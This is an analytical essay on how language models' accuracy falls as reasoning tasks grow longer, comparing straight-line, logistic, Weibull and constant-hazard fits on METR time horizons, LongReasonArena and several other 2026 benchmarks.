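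The straight line here comes mostly from the even spread. As the discussion of LeetCode problems showed, accuracy can also fall in a straight line across a set of problems when it collapses at a different length on each one, if those lengths are evenly spread. In both cases, the slope measures how widely the problems differ and is weak evidence of how fast a model's accuracy falls on any one of them.

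A ten-thousandfold range of error rates is a large assumption, since Chapra and colleagues' fitted rates for Claude differed by only about a factor of ten across three tasks. But LongReasonArena has hundreds of problems, and some have shortcuts. A model that answers a 100,000-line problem in a few dozen tokens has a tiny error rate per counted line, so shortcuts would widen the range considerably.

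### Why the pooled hazard rate falls

Pooled results like these show a falling hazard rate, even though the rate for every problem is constant. Suppose half the problems have a 1% risk of error per step and the other half a 0.01% risk. At the start, the average risk is about 0.5%. After 1,000 steps, almost every attempt on the first half has failed, so nearly all the attempts that are still correct are on the second half, and their average risk is about 0.01%. The average has fallen fiftyfold because the hard problems have dropped out, while the model's risk on each problem has stayed the same.

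The same thing happens in the four-decade example. The pooled hazard rate falls from about 1 in 900 per step at the start to about 1 in 200,000 by step 100,000. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to the pooled accuracies would find k below 1 and might conclude that models make fewer mistakes as they get further into a task.

### The dispute over human time

Researchers have examined this question most closely using human time instead of steps. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the time a human expert needs for each task. The agent's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities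 are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Human time covers more than carrying out steps, so it is not a step count. METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than people because they can write a program in one go. METR also excludes work that someone could easily split up. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, while a step count would treat them as one task a thousand times as long. METR would exclude the running sum too, because it can also be split up easily.

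Human times are also noisy, whereas a program's executed lines can be counted exactly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about 29% of METR's times are expert estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Random errors in the times also flatten the curve, because they mix short tasks with long ones.

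If each agent had a constant hazard rate per minute of human time, as Ord proposed in May 2025, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People didn't fit as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently by counting doublings of time as half-lives.)

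*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same formula, geometric decay in human time, as its null model for a set of programming and math puzzles. It reports that real models' results come close to the formula, although such puzzles often depend on one good idea rather than a long chain of error-free work.

The logistic curve can be derived without assuming that a task is a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares succeeding at a task to winning a game against it. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, a player of strength h beats one of strength t with probability h/(h + t). If the agent's strength is its horizon and the task's strength is its duration, this is the logistic curve with β = 1. This model explains the results about as well as Ord's account.

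*Peto's Paradox and the Future of AI Agents* (Hamilton, January 2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and that the effect is stronger in people. But the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's logistic curve. By an information criterion, each curve was the better fit for seven models.

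This persuaded Ord, who wrote *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. The deciding evidence was that every model had a k significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because the Weibull curve includes geometric decay as a special case and so always fits at least as well. Ord also pointed out that much still depends on the choice of curve. The Weibull estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is about a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

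Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty can produce a k below 1 even if the hazard rate is constant within each task, so a k below 1 doesn't show that the hazard rate falls within a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao (2026) worked it out in full in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Every Weibull curve with k no greater than 1, and every logistic curve with β no greater than 1, exactly matches some mixture of constant-hazard tasks. When Zhao simulated such a mixture, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. GPT-5's curves on LongReasonArena are also within these limits, with a k of about 0.40 and a β of about 0.52.

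METR's tasks differ widely in difficulty at the same length. METR reports that of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5's chance of success had been 50% on every task, six runs would all have succeeded on fewer than 2% of them.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much this matters by giving each task its own difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but less than a minute for tasks chosen at random. METR staff replied that their similar model gave longer 80% horizons and suggested that noise in the estimated human times explained part of the difference.

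### What repeated runs add

Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish a hazard rate that falls during a task from a mixture of tasks with different constant rates. If the rate is constant at λ per hour, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as to succeed once on a two-hour task with the same rate, because both probabilities are exp(−2λ). This holds for every λ, so it also holds on average across tasks, provided that one-hour and two-hour tasks have the same mix of hazard rates. The task length at which one success is as likely as two successes on a one-hour task is more than two hours if the hazard rate falls during a task, and less than two hours if it rises. For a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, this length is 2^(1/k) hours.

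Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no confidence interval in the main analysis that clearly indicated a falling hazard rate. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results indicated a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, the results indicated a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

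A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. Distinguishing these explanations would require observations of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. Zhao's results are still a good reason not to accept the claim that agents get more reliable as they go.

A rough version of the test is possible for LongReasonArena. Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B eight times on the 696 tasks of Level 1. Its score averaged 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.86 points between runs. If the model had the same 49% chance of solving every task, the standard deviation would be 1.9 points. The smaller observed value means Qwen3-8B solves most tasks either nearly every time or almost never. Differences in the number of lines explain only about a tenth of this variation in success rate between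 tasks, judging by how fast the model's accuracy falls between levels.

The gap between the chance of solving a task once and the chance of solving it twice in a row is 696 times the square of the standard deviation, or about 5 points. If each problem had a constant hazard rate, the gap would equal the accuracy lost when the number of steps doubles, which is about 7.6 points for this model. With only eight runs, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 21 points, so the result is compatible with geometric decay on each problem, but also with a hazard rate that rises or falls.

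### Why a high R-squared doesn't settle it

Ding and colleagues support the straight line mainly with R-squared values, such as 0.964 for GPT-5. But a straight line would fit about as well if any of the other curves were true. A straight line fitted to the accuracies that GPT-5's logistic curve gives at 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million lines has an R-squared of 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.96 for the Weibull curve and above 0.99 for the mixture of geometric decays.

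The p-values, all below 0.0001, can't distinguish between the curves either. They test only whether accuracy changes with the number of steps, and it does under any of the curves.

R-squared is especially insensitive to differences at the ends of the curves, where they differ most. At 10 lines, the logistic curve predicts that GPT-5 fails 1.5% of tasks, and the Weibull curve predicts 2.5%. That one percentage point is a large difference for anyone who needs reliable results, but it barely affects R-squared.

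Averaging results in groups creates another problem, because an average over a few similar tasks can look as solid as one over hundreds. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example in which tasks are measured by how long they take humans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR's curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The two-to-four-hour group pulled the curve down, though it had only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and the model failed all of them.

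The same weakness affects the results for single problems, which would otherwise be the best evidence against the pooling explanation. On Two Sum, the straight line had an R-squared of 0.975. But if QwQ's accuracy really fell geometrically, halving with every additional 104 numbers, a straight line through the accuracies at 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 numbers would still have an R-squared of 0.97. The Word Search results cover too short a range to show which curve is right.

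### A test that could decide

A better test would score each curve on individual answers. For every answer, the evaluator takes the probability that the curve gave to what actually happened, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

log-likelihood = Σ [y × ln(A) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − A)]

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A curve that predicts 95% accuracy scores −3.0 for a failure, and one that predicts 99% scores −4.6. The straight line has to stop at 100%, and a single failure there would have a probability of zero and a score of minus infinity. Anyone who defends the line would have to say where it bends.

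This sensitivity is a drawback if the curve has the wrong shape at one end. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026), Alex Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. The curve could be steeper because it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. The test should therefore let each curve level off slightly below 100% at the easy end and, on problems where a model can guess, above zero at the hard end.

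The evaluator should also fit the curves on some lengths and score them on others, for instance by fitting them on tasks of up to 10,000 steps and predicting accuracy at 100,000 and a million. If the held-out tasks are chosen at random, they mostly test the curves at middle lengths, where the curves agree. METR's note held out whole families of similar tasks, which tests whether a curve carries over to new kinds of task but doesn't test whether it carries over to new lengths. Logistic curves with the same steepness for every model predicted best. The Weibull curve and most other logistic versions did about equally well, and Barry didn't test a constant hazard rate.

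A more flexible curve may do better than any of these. Nguyen and Fithian used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, letting the data determine the curve's shape. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the shared-steepness logistic curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. So going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A similar flat stretch could exist for step counts, and none of the four formulas would capture it.

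Most importantly, the evaluator should fit each problem separately. If accuracy decays geometrically on each problem, the logarithm of accuracy will fall linearly with the number of steps, at a different slope for each problem. If the straight-line view holds within problems, accuracy itself will be linear in the logarithm of the number of steps for Two Sum, Word Search and the rest. If accuracy collapses, it will drop sharply at a different length for each problem. Running each input several times would add Zhao's comparison, but with the same problem at several lengths.

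*InteractiveWorld (2026)*, a test of AI assistants that carry out sequences of actions, comes close to this design. It measures each task's length on a reference solution and fits a separate logistic curve for each model and task family. With differences between families removed, success fell by 43 points from the shortest tasks to the longest. But the six families average only 20 tasks each, far too few to compare curve shapes. According to the paper, the longer tasks may also require more searching or have stricter safety rules, so length may not be the cause of the failures.

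LongReasonArena is larger, but its published tasks include only about two inputs per problem at each level, too few for separate fits. Its input generators could produce the hundreds per problem that the test needs, at lengths the evaluator chooses.

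## Whether the straight line holds across models

Ding and colleagues report scores by level for 14 models, so one can check whether strong and weak models lose accuracy at the same rate as tasks get longer. The published results don't allow a separate fit for each problem. The table gives scores for three reasoning models in the revised version of LongReasonArena.

| Model | Level 1 (median 1,197 lines) | Level 2 (median 30,683) | Level 3 (median 183,628) |
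|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 48% | 28% |
| QwQ | 56% | about 21% | about 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | about 14% | 8.5% |

The first two medians are 1.41 decades apart, and the last two are 0.78 decades apart. GPT-5 loses 36 points over the first interval and about 20 over the second, which is 25 and 26 points per decade. The next table gives the same calculation for six models.

| Model | Points lost per decade, Levels 1 to 2 | Points lost per decade, Levels 2 to 3 |
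|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 | 26 |
| o3 | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 15 |
| QwQ | 25 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 4 |

Accuracy for GPT-5 and o3 falls close to a straight line. The other four models lose accuracy much more slowly between Levels 2 and 3 than between Levels 1 and 2. The weaker ones already have low accuracy at Level 2, so it can't fall much further. If Qwen3-8B kept losing 25 points for each tenfold increase in lines after Level 2, it would reach zero at about 115,000 lines, well below the length of the typical Level 3 task. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, starts with lower accuracy and has a shallower slope throughout.

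Chance could explain some of these differences. If every answer were independent, the difference between a model's two slopes would have a standard error of about 4 points. The changes for GPT-5 and o3 are small enough to be noise, while those for QwQ and Qwen3-8B are too large. Claude's drop of 11 points is probably real too, but this is less certain because some answers come from the same problem and so aren't independent.

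The published fits cover only four of these six models, and R-squared can be high despite the bend. A straight line through QwQ's three scores has an R-squared of 0.96, even though the slope falls by nearly two thirds from the first pair of scores to the second.

The slopes are rough because each level covers a wide range of lengths. If accuracy follows a straight line against the logarithm of the number of lines, a level's average accuracy corresponds to the average of its tasks' logarithms, which can differ from the logarithm of the median length. Level 3 runs from 100,000 to a million lines, but its median is 184,000. If the tasks in each half of a level are evenly spread on the logarithmic axis, about 240,000 lines represents Level 3 better than the median does. With that figure, GPT-5's second slope falls from 26 to 23 and o3's from 18 to 16, and the other models flatten slightly more.

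The levels also contain different mixes of problems. LeetCode limits the size of the inputs, so some problems never take 100,000 lines and appear only at the lower levels. Part of the change between levels may therefore come from the different problems rather than the greater number of lines. This affects every model, but not necessarily equally.

### A fixed multiple of another model's steps

Suppose two models have straight lines with the same slope, but one line is higher. If accuracy falls m points with each tenfold increase in steps and the lines are d points apart, the better model reaches any given accuracy on tasks with 10^(d/m) times as many steps. When m is 25, a 25-point lead means ten times as many steps, and a 7.5-point lead means about twice as many. This ratio would then describe how much better one model is than the other at tasks of every length.

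GPT-5 scores 48% at Level 2, almost the same as Qwen3-8B's 49% at Level 1, so at that accuracy GPT-5 can handle about 26 times as many lines as Qwen3-8B. If the two models' scores fell along parallel straight lines, GPT-5's lead would be the same at every level, but it is 35 points at Level 1, 34 at Level 2 and only 19 at Level 3. Extending GPT-5's straight line down to Qwen3-8B's Level 3 score gives about a million lines, only five times as many as at Level 3.

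Even GPT-5 and o3, the two models whose results fit a straight line best, have different slopes. GPT-5 loses about 56 points between Levels 1 and 3, and o3 loses about 42.

A common logistic curve works better than a straight line. If all models share the same steepness and differ only in their 50% horizon, a given percentage increase in steps multiplies every model's odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by the same factor. One model can handle a fixed multiple of another's steps at the same success rate, but the percentage-point gap between their success rates shrinks as both approach zero.

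Between Levels 1 and 2, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 5.7 for both GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B. A logistic curve with the steepness of GPT-5's scores and the height set by Qwen3-8B's Level 1 score predicts that Qwen3-8B will score 15% at Level 2 and 6.5% at Level 3, close to its actual scores of about 14% and 8.5%. A straight line fitted the same way predicts 13% and −7%.

For QwQ, the same method predicts 19% and 8%, while the actual scores are about 21% and 14%. The larger error at Level 3 may come from guesses and shortcuts, which would keep accuracy from falling as far as the curve predicts. Still, these results are consistent with METR's comparison of time-horizon models, in which logistic curves with a shared steepness predicted best.

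Geometric decay also implies that the ratio of two models' horizons is the same at every accuracy level. If the first model has a per-step success rate of p and the second has q, the first model's horizon is ln(q)/ln(p) times the second's. In the running-sum tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 managed about five times as many words as Claude 4 Sonnet at a single accuracy level. Checking that the ratio is fixed would require both models' horizons at several levels.

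The multiple also depends on the task. The rates that Chapra and colleagues fitted imply nearly equal 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the grid task, about nine steps each. On the variable task, Claude's horizon is about 53 steps and Gemini's is about 14. A benchmark that mixed the two tasks would give a multiple between one and four, depending on the mix.

### Choosing problems with the models under test

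Ding and colleagues dropped any problem that GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved in all five Level 3 samples. This filter can change the slopes as well as the scores.

In an invented set of 100 problems, a model always solves 20, solves 50 half the time and never solves the other 30, so it scores 45%. The filter removes the 20 it always solves and one or two of the 50, which lowers its score to about 31%. A second model with the same overall score but unrelated strengths would still score about 45%. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so the second model would probably lose some accuracy too, but usually less than the model used for filtering.

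The filter may therefore partly explain GPT-5's straight line. If removing the filter raised GPT-5's Level 3 score from 28% to 35%, its second slope would be 17 points per decade, and its curve would flatten as most of the others do. The filter could also explain part of the difference in slope between GPT-5 and o3, which wasn't used in the filtering. It can't explain why Claude Opus 4.5's curve flattens, because it lowers Claude's Level 3 score and so makes the second slope steeper.

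The first version of the benchmark used QwQ in its filtering and also tested it alongside other models, so any bias for or against a particular model was more likely to affect QwQ than the others. Among the models with published fits, only QwQ appears in both versions.

QwQ's average score at Level 1 rose from 51% in the first version to 56% in the revised one, although the model is the same. The median Level 1 task shrank from 1,444 lines to 1,197, which accounts for about 2 of the 5 points at 25 points per decade. The change in problems and chance presumably account for the rest. QwQ scored about 20% at Level 2 in both versions, so its slope between the first two levels rose from about 23 to 25 points per decade.

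The corresponding slope for o1 in the first version was about 22, close to o3's 20 in the revised version. The comparison means little, because the models, the problems and the filters all changed, and changes in the benchmark alone can shift a slope by a few points.

### Effort, token limits and repeated runs

A model's settings can also change its curve. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's scores by 2.4 points at Level 1, 1.5 at Level 2 and 5.8 at Level 3. At its usual slope, these gains equal handling about 1.2, 1.1 and 1.7 times as many lines. Only the Level 3 gain is clearly larger than sampling error. With high effort, GPT-5's score falls by 26 points per tenfold increase in lines between Levels 1 and 2, and by 21 between Levels 2 and 3. This makes its curve look a little less straight, but chance could explain the difference.

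Qwen3-8B's Level 3 score hardly changed with a longer context window, so a common token limit is probably not the main reason the score is low.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that effort had a much larger effect on a simpler task. They gave models shuffled statements about a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 averaged 77% without reasoning, 98% with low effort and 99.9% with high effort.

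In a separate test with 2,048 people in the line, it scored 67% without reasoning, 65% with low effort, 85% with medium and 94% with high. Accuracy at medium and high effort was almost the same on the shorter lines, so a slope measured there would have missed the difference. The longest set also presented the statements differently, which could also have contributed to the decline. When the researchers reworded and reshuffled the statements without changing the answer, high-effort accuracy on this set was only 65%. A model also doesn't have to follow the whole line, because a single statement about the person at one end reveals which end it is.

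Average scores on LongReasonArena are stable across repeated runs. In the first version, QwQ's Level 1 score ranged from 49.6% to 53.5% across random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. Qwen3-8B varied about as little in the revised version. If scores at the other levels are equally stable, a rerun would typically change the first slope by about 1 point per decade and the second by less than 2, which is a smaller effect than that of the choice of tasks.

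The human baseline doesn't show whether people follow the same line, because the students answered only Level 1 questions and so there is no human slope to compare with the models' slopes. Their 75% accuracy also comes from only 20 questions, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. That range includes the Level 1 scores of both QwQ and GPT-5.

### Newer models on similar tests

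GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer among the strongest models. As of early December 2026, nobody has published LongReasonArena results for their successors, so it isn't known whether the line stays straight, moves up or changes slope. The closest evidence comes from other benchmarks whose tasks can be made longer.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. In each case, a model had to predict the program's output on two inputs, one of which caused a longer execution, without running code or using other tools. The table shows the results at high reasoning effort and the change in the odds of failure, calculated from the scores.

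| Model | Shorter execution | Longer execution | Points lost | Odds of failure multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 16 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 21 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 23 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 38 | 5.7 |

In percentage points, Qwen3.8-27B lost more than twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a straight line with the same slope doesn't fit all the models. The factors in the last column are much closer together, as a common logistic curve predicts. Qwen's is the largest, but each score is based on 400 answers, so chance could account for much of the difference. With reasoning turned off, Qwen scored 12% on the shorter executions and 13% on the longer ones, already so close to the floor that length made no visible difference.

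Chen and colleagues caution that a longer input also changes the numbers involved, the path through the program and sometimes the length of the answer, so they don't attribute the whole loss to the number of steps.

They also compared different Python programs, controlling for the model, the question type and the amount of data the program held at once. Doubling the execution length then multiplied the odds of an error by only 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11), while GPT-5's logistic curve on LongReasonArena implies a factor of about 1.43. The comparison isn't exact, since the controls remove the contrast between the shorter and longer inputs, and the researchers count small interpreter instructions instead of lines. But it suggests that execution length predicts a model's performance better across inputs to one program than across different programs.

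A logic benchmark shows a longer plateau. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight reasoning models sets of facts and rules and asked whether a statement could be proved from them. They varied the depth of the proof from 0 to 22. Over that range, the median number of steps in a standard solver's proof of provable statements grew from 3 to 16,812, so depth increases roughly with the logarithm of the number of required steps.

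Half the statements were provable, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate through depth 12, then dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and ended near chance. The median proof took 1,424 solver steps at depth 12 and 4,670 at depth 16, so GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to about three times as many steps as Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the other models approached chance after depth 10.

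The bend is clear in the average for four open models. Between depths 0 and 4, the solver's step count grew by a factor of 21, but accuracy fell by only about 1 point. Between depths 4 and 10, the count grew by a factor of 11 and accuracy fell by 28 points. A straight line could fit the second range, but the same line would fit the first badly.

Longer proofs also came with longer inputs. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues used sets of facts and rules of the same length at every depth, the four models' accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. In the original test, it had fallen from 99% to 70%. Accuracy therefore falls with depth even when input length is fixed, but the original slope included the effect of longer inputs, as LongReasonArena's probably does. Token limits also affected the models differently, since the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, while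 most of the others stayed far below their limits.

Some tests are too easy to show how accuracy changes with the number of steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of simple deductions. Most scored at or near 100% on chains of 1 to 64 steps, and only some of the reasoning models declined at 128. The lowest-scoring small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 70% at 128 steps (95% interval 48% to 86%). In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek V3.2 had an error rate of only about 1% on the largest problems.

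In other tests, models differ in how fast their scores fall as well as in how high they are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1's scores fell only gradually as proof problems grew, and GPT-5.2's fell somewhat faster. GPT-5 and o3 dropped below 40% on the longest problems. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the lowest-scoring models, most of which already did poorly on very small problems. On LongReasonArena, however, Claude's scores fall at almost the same rate as GPT-5's over the first two levels. A model's decline on one kind of task is therefore a poor predictor of its decline on another.

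The newest models in these comparisons used tools on computer terminal tasks made up of several segments. According to *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. The average pass rate per segment was 88% for Sonnet and 74% for GLM. Over six segments, this modest gap compounds to 47% against 16%.

If those rates were the same for every segment, Sonnet could complete about 2.4 times as many segments as GLM at any given accuracy. But the close match with the six-segment results isn't evidence of geometric decay, because the average is the geometric mean of the six segments' pass rates. Raising it to the sixth power always gives the share of runs that passed all six, however much the rates vary.
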